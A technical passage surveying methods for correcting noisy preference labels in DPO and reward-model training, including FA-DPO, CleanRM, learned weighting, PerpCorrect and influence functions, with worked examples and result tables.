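The simplest remedy is to estimate a noise rate for each group, or stratum, and correct each group by its own rate. The correction still works when the noise rate is above 50%. For the tax pairs, it gives $(0.41-0.65)/(1-1.3) = 0.80$, and the negative divisor restores the order. Using rDPO with a rate of 65% is the same as reversing every tax label and assuming a rate of 35%.

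But labels this noisy carry little information. As a rough rule, a noisy pair is worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones, so the everyday pairs are worth 44,100 clean pairs and the tax pairs only 900. Dropping the tax pairs would remove 2% of the total, but it would leave the model with no preference data on tax.

A random audit of 400 pairs would include about 40 tax pairs. If 26 of them had wrong labels, the 95% interval for that group's error rate would be 50–78%. The lower limit is just under 50%, so the auditor couldn't quite rule out that most tax labels are right. Drawing 200 pairs at random from each group would narrow the interval to 58–71%. To estimate the average error rate for the whole pool, the auditor would then weight the tax rate by 0.1 and the other group's rate by 0.9. The margin of error on that average would grow only from 3.9 to 4.5 points.

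The auditor should choose the groups before looking at the disagreements. Suppose the noise rate is 20% everywhere and someone splits the 400 pairs into 20 groups of 20. There is nearly an even chance that at least one group will have a disagreement rate of 40% or more.

Groups that depend on the recorded label need particular care. Suppose the longer answer is better in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators who like long answers mislabel 5% of those pairs and 35% of the 500 where the shorter answer is better.

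| | Label favours the longer answer | Label favours the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better (500 pairs) | 475 | 25 |
| Shorter answer is better (500 pairs) | 175 | 325 |

The recorded label is wrong in 27% of the pairs where it favours the longer answer (175 of 650) and in 7% of the pairs where it favours the shorter one (25 of 350). These figures help the auditor decide which labels to distrust, but a corrected loss needs the rates of 5% and 35%, which the auditor gets by grouping the pairs by careful label rather than by recorded label.

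### Why noisy labels cannot give a rate for each pair

Using one noise rate per group is crude, since some tax questions are easy and some everyday ones are hard. Ideally each pair would have its own rate, but a pool with one noisy label per pair doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

For a given pair, let $P^*$ be the clean probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. As before, μ is the probability that a true preference for $y_1$ appears as one for $y_2$, and ν is the probability of the opposite error. The recorded probability is then

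$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\mu)P^* + \nu(1-P^*).$$

This is one equation with three unknowns. Setting $\mu = \nu = \varepsilon$ still leaves two. The recorded 68% from the earlier example fits all of these explanations:

| Clean probability $P^*$ | Noise rate ε |
|---|---|
| 100% | 32% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 68% | 0% |
| 20% | 80% |

In the last row, even the order of the answers is different. Additional noisy labels from the same source would make the 68% estimate more precise, but they would not distinguish between the four explanations. With only one label per pair, a model also has to estimate the 68% from similar pairs.

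One way around this is to assume that clean preferences never vary and that no pair has a noise rate above 50%. The rate is then the share of labels in the minority. But under these assumptions, any pair on which clean preferences are evenly split appears to have 50% noise, and the tax pairs have noise rates above the limit. Another option is to assume that the rate depends in a simple way on a few visible features.

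Clean labels offer a third way. If the reference set shows what $P^*$ is for similar pairs, then under equal error rates

$$\varepsilon = \frac{P^* - P_\varepsilon}{2P^*-1}.$$

This is the earlier two-accuracy formula applied to a small neighbourhood of pairs. The divisor approaches zero for close calls, which makes their noise rate almost impossible to estimate. That rate matters little, because flipping labels barely changes a preference probability that is already near one half.

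### FA-DPO: predicting flips from features

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, rely on features and use no clean set. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), assumes that an annotator first forms a Bradley–Terry preference and that some outside influence, such as distraction, then reverses the label with a probability $\varepsilon(z)$ that depends on the pair $z$. The loss uses the same likelihood as UDPO, with $\varepsilon(z)$ in place of a single rate:

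$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon(z))\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon(z)\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

A pair with a predicted noise rate of 50% has no effect on training. If the rate is above 50%, training on the pair moves the model towards the answer labelled as worse, so the loss can in principle correct for the wrong labels in a group like the tax pairs.

FA-DPO uses a logistic regression to predict $\varepsilon(z)$ from the answers' lengths, their log-probabilities under the model being trained, and their DPO rewards. The inputs are the average of each quantity over the two answers and the absolute difference between them, so swapping the answers changes none of the six numbers. The regression can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ greatly, but it can't learn that annotators err more when the shorter answer is better.

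Training begins with a warm-up of the language model, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. The warmed-up model helps to fit the flip model, and training then alternates between the two models. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss has the right optimum if the flip rates are correct, and that the flip model converges quickly if the language model's preferences are correct. Each theorem assumes that one of the models is already correct, so together they don't show that the alternating procedure finds the right answer from a noisy start.

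To test the method, Xu and colleagues built a random logistic model on the same kinds of features and reversed the label wherever the model gave a flip probability above 0.8. They tuned the model so that a chosen share of the labels was reversed. The noise was therefore close to 100% in one region of the feature space and absent elsewhere, a more extreme version of the tax example. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean test pairs, then the win rate against the starting model as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

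| Dataset and added flips | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, none | 68.2 / 67.0% | 70.1 / 65.6% | 73.1 / 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6 / 56.4% | 61.7 / 54.9% | 69.8 / 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9 / 64.4% | 47.7 / 57.8% | 70.8 / 69.8% |
| Golden HH, none | 98.9 / 87.0% | 96.8 / 77.3% | 99.6 / 88.7% |
| Golden HH, 20% | 83.5 / 30.0% | 87.8 / 53.6% | 98.1 / 82.9% |
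| Golden HH, 40% | 58.6 / 26.9% | 56.8 / 54.1% | 98.8 / 78.6% |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely falls as flips increase, while rDPO does no better than plain DPO at 40% flips. Larger models gave similar results. With 40% flips on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO reached 78.9% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B and 78.5% with Mistral-7B, at least 12 points ahead of every other method. Concentrated flips also seem to do more harm than uniform ones. On Golden HH, adding only 10% concentrated flips cut DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%, a much steeper fall than Gao and colleagues saw at low noise rates, though they used different models and judges.

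The test favours FA-DPO, because the simulated flips follow the kind of rule it can learn. To make the task harder, the researchers gave it only the two length features in the runs with added flips. Its predicted rates still explained 87% of the variation in the true rates, so length must have largely determined which labels were wrong. The rows without added flips are a better guide to real annotation errors. In those rows, FA-DPO was about 5 points more accurate than DPO on UltraFeedback, but its win rate was no higher.

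Removing the warm-up also cut accuracy on Golden HH with 20% flips from 98.6% to 85.0% in one setting and from 98.4% to 77.0% in another. A practitioner with a paired audit could rely less on the warm-up by fitting the logistic regression directly to the audited pairs, with disagreement between the old and careful labels as the outcome. With 80 disagreements, the regression can support about six features at most. The careful annotators also make more mistakes on hard pairs, so the regression would overstate the noise on those pairs unless their errors match the pool's.

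### How CleanRM works

Pan and colleagues use clean data to estimate the error rates for each example. CleanRM trains a reward model on ratings of single answers, such as likes and dislikes, and doesn't handle pairs. The true rating $r^*$ and the recorded rating $r$ are each 0 or 1. The error rates are again μ, for a true 1 recorded as 0, and ν, for a true 0 recorded as 1.

A network reads the prompt and answer and predicts both rates, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$. CleanRM then uses them to compute a recovered rating:

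$$\hat r^* = \frac{r-\hat\nu}{1-\hat\mu-\hat\nu}.$$

If 30% of true 1s are recorded as 0 and 10% of true 0s are recorded as 1, the correction replaces a recorded 1 with 1.5 and a recorded 0 with −0.17. These values average to the true rating. When the true rating is 1, the average is $0.7\times1.5 - 0.3\times0.17$, which is 1 up to rounding. When the true rating is 0, the average is 0.

Next, CleanRM compares the recovered ratings with the clean ones by optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The distance between a noisy example and a clean one is the difference between their ratings plus the distance between a language model's representations of their texts. Without the text distance, optimal transport could match a recipe to a piece of legal advice with the same rating. Training adjusts the predicted noise rates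 to reduce the total distance.

Once the rates are fixed, a second network learns the reward. Write $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ for its loss when the rating is 1 and when it is 0. CleanRM replaces them with

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\hat\nu)\,\ell_1 - \hat\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\hat\mu-\hat\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\hat\mu)\,\ell_0 - \hat\nu\,\ell_1}{1-\hat\mu-\hat\nu}.$$

This is the same correction that rDPO uses, but with two noise rates instead of one. In the example, a recorded 1 has the loss $1.5\,\ell_1 - 0.5\,\ell_0$. If the predicted rates are correct, the corrected loss averaged over the random errors equals the loss on the true rating.

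For preference pairs, the corrected loss would reduce to rDPO with a different ε for each pair only if μ and ν were equal within every pair. Random order makes them equal on average over the pool, but not for an individual pair. In the length example, the error rate for a pair is 5% if the longer answer is better and 35% if the shorter one is, regardless of the order of the answers. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairs to future work.

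### What CleanRM assumes

The theorem that CleanRM can identify the noise rates requires $\mu+\nu<1$ for every example. It therefore doesn't cover noise like that of the tax pairs, where both rates are 65% and $\mu+\nu=1.3$.

The theorem also needs the match to link each noisy example only to very similar clean examples, and these must include both true ratings. Without nearby examples whose true rating is 1, there is no local evidence of how often a 1 turns into a 0. But if a rating depends clearly on the text, a small enough neighbourhood will usually contain only one rating, so the assumption fits best where people honestly disagree about nearly identical answers. A small clean set will also seldom have close neighbours of either rating for every example.

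The proof and the algorithm also use different ratings. The proof uses the average recorded rating for examples with the same text and true rating, and the rating recovered from that average is exactly 0 or 1. The algorithm has only one recorded rating per example, so its recovered ratings take values such as 1.5 and −0.17. Positive predicted noise rates always push these values outside the range from 0 to 1, further from the clean ratings. If the matching penalty simply grew with distance, predicting no noise at all would minimize it.

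CleanRM rescales the rating and text costs within each batch, which changes this comparison and may prevent that outcome. The theorem doesn't cover the rescaling, so only the experiments support the claim that the predicted rates are useful.

### How well CleanRM did

The experiments used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues converted each dataset's scores to labels of 0 or 1, treated those labels as clean, and reserved 5% of the training data as the clean set. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated answers, so 5% is roughly 1,800 answers, several times the 400 pairs in the running audit.

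They then corrupted the rest of the training data, using a reward model trained on the uncorrupted data to set each rating's probability of flipping. The noise therefore varies between examples, but it depends on features of the text that a reward model can detect. Real errors that depend on an annotator's mood or a misunderstood instruction would be harder to predict.

The table gives $R^2$ on clean test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse.

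| Method | Clean set? | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Gold Loss Correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM has the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets. Its lead over TrainRef, the best earlier method, is clearest on HelpSteer. On UltraFeedback the lead is only 0.013, and the table lists no margins of error. CleanRM does less well on mean absolute error. Its error on HelpSteer is 0.163, more than twice the best result of 0.076. $R^2$ is based on squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight, so CleanRM seems to make fewer large mistakes but more small ones.

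Results for the earlier methods give little reason to think that clean data alone makes the difference. TrainRef uses the clean set and SelectiveRM, an earlier method from the same group, doesn't, but they perform almost equally well. Pan and colleagues write that methods with clean data generally do better than those without. But among the methods with statistical guarantees, NDX, which uses no clean data, beat all three earlier methods that do, including Gold Loss Correction, on every dataset.

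To see which parts of CleanRM matter, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One global rate, corrected loss | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Rate for each example, loss that predicts the recorded rating | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Full CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, a single rate achieves a little over half of the improvement. But this version also forces μ and ν to be equal, so some of the remaining gain could come from letting the two error rates differ rather than from giving each example its own rates. Gold Loss Correction lets the two differ but uses global rates, and it scored only 0.076. This suggests that most of the gain comes from varying the rates between examples, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

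The third row uses the same approach as FA-DPO and UDPO, in which the model predicts the recorded label. This approach did worse here than the unbiased correction, but Wang and colleagues found that UDPO usually did somewhat better than rDPO on pairs. No experiment yet explains the difference.

CleanRM's lead over TrainRef shrank to between 0.010 and 0.017 when the researchers repeated the PKU-SafeRLHF test with four other base models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They also used several of the reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning, and measured how often the trained models responded safely to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. The judge counted every refusal as safe, so a model that refused all requests would have scored 1. The scores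 show that the reward model discouraged harmful answers, but not whether the language model remained helpful.

### Learning weights instead of rates

A practitioner can also learn a weight for each pair without estimating the noise rates. In bilevel optimization, an inner loop trains the language model on the weighted noisy pairs, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to lower the trained model's loss on the reference set.

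Qu and colleagues work out what the ideal weights would be for DPO. For a given pair, let $g^+$ be the weight on a label that favours $y_1$ and $g^-$ the weight on a label that favours $y_2$. Weighted training multiplies the recorded odds by $g^+/g^-$, so the model learns the clean odds when

$$\frac{g^+}{g^-} = \frac{P^*}{1-P^*}\Big/\frac{P_\varepsilon}{1-P_\varepsilon}.$$

For the better everyday answer, the clean odds are 4 and the recorded odds are 2.45, so labels in its favour need 1.6 times the weight of labels against it. For the better tax answer, the recorded odds are only 0.69, so labels in its favour need 5.8 times the weight. Weighting can therefore restore the right order without negative weights, even when most labels are wrong.

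The formula requires $P^*$, which the practitioner is trying to learn, so the formula can only serve as a target. Qu and colleagues prove that the ideal bilevel solution reaches this target if the weights can take any positive value for each pair and the full distributions of clean and noisy labels are known. Every kind of pair must also have some chance of entering both the training set and the reference set, and that chance can't depend on the true label. For example, an auditor may oversample tax questions but may not discard pairs because the clean label contradicted the noisy one.

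In practice a small network sets the weights. This idea comes from Meta-Weight-Net, a 2019 method that learns to map an example's loss to a weight. In the DPO version, the network receives the difference between the two answers' rewards and their sum, and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Each update of the network goes as follows:

1. Take a trial training step on a batch of noisy pairs with their current weights.
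2. Measure the DPO loss on a batch of reference pairs, and find the direction in which changing the model would raise that loss fastest.
3. Move the model slightly in that direction and slightly in the opposite one, and compare each noisy pair's loss at the two points.
4. Adjust the network to raise the weight of pairs whose loss rises and falls with the reference loss, and lower the weight of pairs whose loss moves the other way.
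5. Discard the trial step and take the real one with the new weights.

Training on a wrongly labelled pair often raises the loss on the reference set, so the pair's weight falls. Approximating the derivative by comparing losses at two nearby points uses much less memory than computing it exactly. Qu and colleagues also train only a small set of added parameters and update the weighting network once every ten steps.

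### Weights learned with and without clean pairs

In July 2026, Qu and colleagues compared this method with PACMR-DPO, their own variant that needs no clean labels. PACMR-DPO translates a prompt into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should leave the better answer the same. The outer goal is now for the model to prefer the same answer under both versions of the prompt, counting only pairs on which the model is at least 60% confident.

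A model can be consistent and wrong, so the researchers took a model trained without added flips and compared its verdicts with the datasets' original labels. The model gave the same verdict after translation on 94% of the confident TL;DR pairs and 97% of the confident HH pairs, but its verdicts matched the original labels on only 83% of those TL;DR pairs and 76% of those HH pairs. A model trained on flipped labels would probably do worse.

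The clean sets had weaknesses too. They contained 256 pairs for TL;DR and 512 for HH, drawn from the training data in proportion to its categories. Three language models checked each label, and the researchers reversed it only when all three judged it wrong. If each model independently caught 80% of the wrong labels, all three would catch the same wrong label only 51% of the time. If 25% of the HH labels were wrong at first, matching the reversal rate that Yeh and colleagues found, about 12% of the labels in the clean set would still be wrong.

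The set-up otherwise matched the earlier test of rDPO, with uniform random flips. The table gives win-scores against plain DPO, where 1 means as many wins as losses. It also includes rDPO, which was given the true rate of added flips, and a fixed rule that sets each weight to $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the pair's current margin.

| Dataset and flips | rDPO | Fixed rule | Weights learned from clean pairs | PACMR-DPO |
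|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| HH, 20% | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| HH, 30% | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.59 | 1.61 |
| HH, 40% | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.24 |

Of the two ways of learning weights, PACMR-DPO scored higher in five rows and the clean-set version in one, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.05, so most of the gaps could be due to chance. With 20% of labels flipped, PACMR-DPO won 62% of its TL;DR comparisons and lost 14%, while the clean-set version won 53% and lost 11%.

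The comparison with the fixed rule gives weaker support for using a clean set. The rule needs no reference pairs or second network, yet it matched or beat the weights learned from clean pairs in three of the six rows. Learning the weights helped mainly at higher noise rates, but with 40% of labels flipped on HH, PACMR-DPO still barely separated correct labels from flipped ones, giving them average weights of 0.52 and 0.50.

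PACMR-DPO's advantage also depends on its confidence threshold. On TL;DR with 20% flips, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% lowered its win-score from 1.48 to 1.34, below that of the clean-set version. On HH at the same flip rate, 70% was the best threshold. A team without clean pairs has little basis for choosing a threshold, so a small reference set may still be useful for tuning a method that doesn't train on it.

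These experiments used only uniform flips, the case where weighting individual pairs helps least. In a pool like the one with tax questions, the model may learn the wrong order for tax answers, and a weighting rule based on the model's margin would then favour the wrong labels. The reference pairs could counteract this, but 256 pairs drawn in proportion to the pool would include only about 26 on tax. The weighting network's only inputs are the two rewards, so it gives a tax pair and an everyday pair with the same rewards the same weight. Adding the topic as an input would let it weight them differently, if the reference set contained enough tax pairs to learn from.

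## Finding bad pairs and flipping or dropping them

A practitioner can look for wrong labels and change the data before training, whereas corrected losses and learned weights leave the labels unchanged. A detector gives each pair a suspicion score, which should rise with the probability that the label is wrong. The practitioner uses the reference set to choose a threshold, then flips or drops the pairs that score above it. Any training method can use the cleaned pool. But a detector has to be right about individual pairs, not just on average like an estimated noise rate, and flipping a correct label creates a new error.

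### What flipping does to the noise rate

Let recall $R$ be the share of wrong labels that the detector flags, and let the false-alarm rate $F$ be the share of correct labels that it flags. After flipping, the wrong labels are the ones the detector missed plus the correct ones it flagged:

$$\text{residual noise} = \varepsilon(1-R) + (1-\varepsilon)F.$$

With 80% recall and 10% false alarms, flipping cuts the noise from 20% to 12%. In a pool with 10% noise, the same detector raises it to 11%, because it breaks nine correct labels for every eight wrong ones it repairs. Flipping reduces the noise only if

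$$\varepsilon > \frac{F}{R+F},$$

which is 11.1% for this detector. This is the same as requiring that more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. That share is called the detector's precision.

### Setting the threshold

A paired audit provides the data needed to measure a detector. Suppose 80 of the 400 old labels are wrong, and at some threshold the detector flags 64 of those and 32 of the 320 correct ones. Its precision is 64/96, or 67% (95% interval 57–75%), so flipping the flagged labels would very probably reduce the noise. These counts are trustworthy only if the detector did not train on the audited pairs.

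Overall precision can look acceptable even when the threshold is bad. If a slightly lower threshold flags 20 more pairs and only 8 of them have wrong labels, overall precision is still 62%, but flipping those pairs raises the residual noise from 12% to 13%. The best threshold for flipping is where a pair's label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

If the clean pairs have no old labels, the practitioner can flip a random sample of the clean labels and count how many the detector catches. This measures recall on random flips. Recall on real errors will probably be lower, because real errors are more often on hard pairs.

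### How PerpCorrect works

PerpCorrect, which Kong and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, is an early and complete version of this procedure. Its suspicion score uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text $s$ of $t$ tokens (words or pieces of words),

$$\text{PPL}(s) = \exp\Big(-\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(s_i\mid s_{<i})\Big).$$

The score, PPLDiff, compares the prompt followed by each of the two answers:

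$$\text{PPLDiff} = \log\text{PPL}([x;y_w]) - \log\text{PPL}([x;y_l]).$$

If the average log-probability per token is −1.2 with the answer labelled better and −1.0 with the other, PPLDiff is 0.2. A model that has learned people's preferences should give a higher average log-probability with the better answer, so a high PPLDiff signals a bad pair.

Off-the-shelf language models are poor detectors. Kong and colleagues computed average PPLDiff with 14 of them and found values close to zero. On HH-RLHF the averages ran from −0.20 to −0.11, and on SHP all 14 models found the preferred answers slightly more surprising. PerpCorrect therefore trains a surrogate, a separate model used only for detection:

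1. Train the surrogate with DPO on the clean pairs, of which about 50 are enough according to Kong and colleagues.
2. Compute PPLDiff for every pair in the pool.
3. Fit two normal curves to these values, one centred below zero for correct labels and its mirror image above zero for wrong ones. The fit also gives an estimate of the noise rate.
4. Take the pairs with the lowest PPLDiff as they are and the pairs with the highest PPLDiff with their labels flipped. Add both to the clean pairs and train the surrogate again.
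5. Repeat, adding more pairs each time. Then choose the round in which the two curves overlap least, and flip every label beyond the point where they cross.

The curves mirror each other because flipping a label swaps the two answers, which changes the sign of PPLDiff. The method works if the errors are random, but if annotators err mostly on hard pairs, the PPLDiff values of the mislabeled pairs will cluster near zero and the curves will fit them poorly.

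The crossing point is where a label has an even chance of being wrong. If the curves have centres at $-\mu$ and $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $s$, it lies at

$$\tau = \frac{s^2}{2\mu}\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

At 20% noise with $\mu = s$, the threshold is $0.69s$. The detector catches 62% of the wrong labels, flags 4.5% of the correct ones and leaves 11% noise, while a threshold of zero would leave 16%. If the curves are twice as far apart, only 1.7% of the labels remain wrong. At 10% noise with $\mu = s$, the threshold rises to $1.10s$ and 7% of the labels remain wrong. A stricter threshold can therefore make flipping worthwhile even in a fairly clean pool.

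The area where the curves overlap equals the residual noise in the formula above. Kong and colleagues use it as the assumed noise rate when they combine PerpCorrect with rDPO or conservative DPO. However, this estimate is only as accurate as the fit. Step 4 also trains the surrogate on its own classifications, which can push the curves apart even when those classifications are wrong. Counting mistakes on held-out audited pairs is a safer check.

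The paper is inconsistent about which labels to flip. In its introduction and in the step that adds reliable pairs, a high PPLDiff indicates a wrong label, but the description of the final correction and the pseudocode both flip the labels *below* the threshold. Anyone who implemented the pseudocode literally would flip the labels that the method considers correct and keep the others, leaving 98% noise where the procedure should leave 2%.

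### PerpCorrect's results and cost

The table compares DPO on the noisy pool with DPO on the pool that PerpCorrect cleaned, using the same reward accuracy measure as before.

| Model and dataset | Training data | 10% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Golden HH | Noisy | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, Golden HH | Cleaned | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
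| Phi-2, OASST1 | Noisy | 66.9% | 62.6% | 58.4% | 52.4% |
| Phi-2, OASST1 | Cleaned | 71.3% | 69.0% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

With 40% of the labels flipped on Golden HH, PerpCorrect raised accuracy from 53.15% to 94.92%. The gains on OASST1 are smaller but more impressive, because rDPO did worse than plain DPO on that dataset. Standard deviations across repeated runs are at most 2.5 points, too small to explain these gains.

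Both tests suit the method because they use randomly flipped labels, as the mirrored curves assume. The FA-DPO experiments showed that Golden HH is also an easy dataset. Neither test shows how PerpCorrect would handle annotators who share a bias. If the clean labels have the same bias, the surrogate will learn it and flip correct labels to match.

Adding PerpCorrect to rDPO on Golden HH changed accuracy by −0.7 points with 10% of labels flipped, −0.2 at 20%, +0.9 at 30% and +5.3 at 40%. The first three changes are within the variation between runs. Except at 40%, plain DPO was slightly more accurate than rDPO on the cleaned data, perhaps because the cleaning left little noise for rDPO to correct. With reinforcement learning, PerpCorrect also helped most at high noise, raising accuracy from 86.3% to 93.2% at 40% but making almost no difference at 10%.

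Cleaning and training together took about 24 hours, compared with 12 for training alone. Most of the extra time went into computing PPLDiff for the whole pool in every round.

### When dropping beats flipping

Dropping flagged pairs shrinks the pool but cannot turn a correct label into a wrong one. The table compares the options using the earlier rough rule that a noisy pair is worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones, for 100,000 pairs and the detector with 80% recall and 10% false alarms.

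| Initial noise | Action | Pairs left | Noise left | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 100,000 | 20% | 36,000 |
| 20% | Flip | 100,000 | 12% | 57,800 |
| 20% | Drop | 76,000 | 5.3% | 60,800 |
| 10% | None | 100,000 | 10% | 64,000 |
| 10% | Flip | 100,000 | 11% | 60,800 |
| 10% | Drop | 83,000 | 2.4% | 75,200 |

When the detector flags only a small part of a mostly correct pool, the same arithmetic shows, as a simple guide, that flipping the flagged labels is best if more than about three quarters of them are wrong, dropping them is best if the share is between one quarter and three quarters, and leaving them alone is best if it is lower. A group in which half the labels are wrong carries no information, whether or not they are flipped.

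Experiments on real data also favour dropping. Yeh and Li tested five detectors on four datasets, using each detector with both flipping and dropping. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. Dropping gave a higher average score than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Dropping beat no cleaning in 13 cases, while flipping did so in only 3. The table shows average scores for the best detector, a majority vote of six public reward models.

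| Dataset | No cleaning | Drop | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Flipping clearly helped only on HH-RLHF, where relabelling has found that about a quarter of the labels are reversed. On PKU-SafeRLHF it halved the score. The other datasets may have too few reversed labels for flipping to help, but Yeh and Li had no verified labels, so they could not measure recall or false alarms. An audited sample from each dataset would show whether this is the reason.

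Many flagged pairs also have problems that flipping cannot fix. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as vague questions or requests to describe products without any data about them. Some of the flagged labels were correct. This difficulty did not arise with PerpCorrect, because its errors were random flips of good pairs, which can be fully repaired by flipping them back.

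An earlier paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), reports that flipping the 20% of pairs with the lowest "preference strength" did improve a reward model. Yeh and Li tested a similar measure, the gap between the two answers' rewards averaged over eight reward models. Flipping the pairs with the smallest gaps lowered the average score on three datasets and barely changed it on UltraFeedback.

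Yeh and Li conclude that dropping 20–30% of the pairs works best, but their results vary by dataset. With the reward-gap detector, dropping 30% of HH-RLHF raised the score from 6.00 to 6.33. On UltraFeedback, every rate they tried lowered the score, which fell steadily from 3.99 at 10% to 3.73 at 40%.

False alarms matter less when the pool is very large. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes filtering tens of millions of pairs with a "gold" reward model trained on human-verified ones. The developers kept a pair only if its label matched the preference of the gold model and of either a group of LLM judges or their best current reward model. They also tried flipping the discarded pairs instead of dropping them.

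### What dropping removes

Detectors make more mistakes on hard prompts, so dropping flagged pairs removes more of the data on topics where a model most needs training. Suppose the pool has 90,000 everyday pairs and 10,000 on tax law, and the detector flags 80% of the wrong labels in both groups, but also 10% of the correct everyday labels and 40% of the correct tax labels.

| | Everyday pairs | Tax pairs |
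|---|---|---|
| Noise before cleaning | 15% | 65% |
| Precision of the flags | 59% | 79% |
| Pairs left after dropping | 71,550 | 3,400 |
| Noise after dropping | 3.8% | 38% |
| Noise after flipping | 11.5% | 27% |

Dropping the flagged pairs removes two thirds of the tax pairs and cuts their share of the pool from 10% to 4.5%. Here it would be better to drop the flagged everyday pairs and flip the flagged tax pairs, but a practitioner can only know this after auditing enough tax pairs to measure the detector's precision on them separately. If the detector itself ranked confident mistakes higher and misjudged four fifths of the tax pairs, flipping would raise the noise in those pairs to 80%.

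Cleaning can also remove honest disagreement. Suppose an answer wins 80% of clean comparisons and no labels are corrupted, but a detector flags 80% of the labels against this answer and 10% of those in its favour. Flipping the flagged labels would raise the answer's recorded win rate to 88%, and dropping them would raise it to about 95%.

### Influence functions

PerpCorrect uses the clean pairs to train a detector. Influence functions use them to ask how each training pair affects a model already trained on the noisy pool. For a pair $z$ with loss $\ell(z)$, the influence on the reference loss $L_{\text{clean}}$ is

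$$I(z) = -\nabla L_{\text{clean}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z).$$

Each $\nabla$ is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that loss fastest. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how strongly the rest of the pool limits a change in each direction. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would raise the loss on the clean pairs, so the pair is suspect. Learning weights by bilevel optimization uses a similar comparison but leaves out $H$.

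Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is impossible for a large model. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) approximate it and compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression takes 11 hours and the remaining calculation takes 92 seconds.

They tested influence functions on biased errors, which are more realistic than uniform flips. In 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, they reversed 6.6% of the labels so that the longer answer was marked as preferred. The reference set contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter. Influence functions had an AUC of 0.80, meaning they had an 80% chance of ranking a random reversed label as more suspicious than a random unreversed one. Other scores based on the reward model had AUCs of about 0.6. For labels reversed to favour flattering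 answers, influence functions had an AUC of 0.71.

With an AUC of 0.80, the detector's ranking is useful for flipping only at the top, where labels are most likely to be reversed. At 80% recall, the detector also flagged 34% of the unreversed labels. Flipping everything it flagged would raise the added noise from 6.6% to 33%. Flipping at that threshold would reduce noise only if the initial noise rate were above 30%.

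When Min and colleagues flipped only the most suspicious labels, 9.8% of the pool, the reward model's accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on test pairs where the shorter answer was preferred but fell from 45% to 38% where the longer one was preferred. Weighted by the sizes of the two sets, overall accuracy rose from 47% to 49%. A model trained without the added bias also scored 49%, no better than guessing. The flips therefore seem to have changed how the model scores length more than they improved its ability to identify the better answer.

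A smaller study found little benefit from dropping harmful pairs. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 short TL;DR comparisons and measured each training pair's influence on 100 validation pairs. Removing the most harmful 10% of the training pairs raised accuracy on 1,000 test pairs by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as training on all the pairs.

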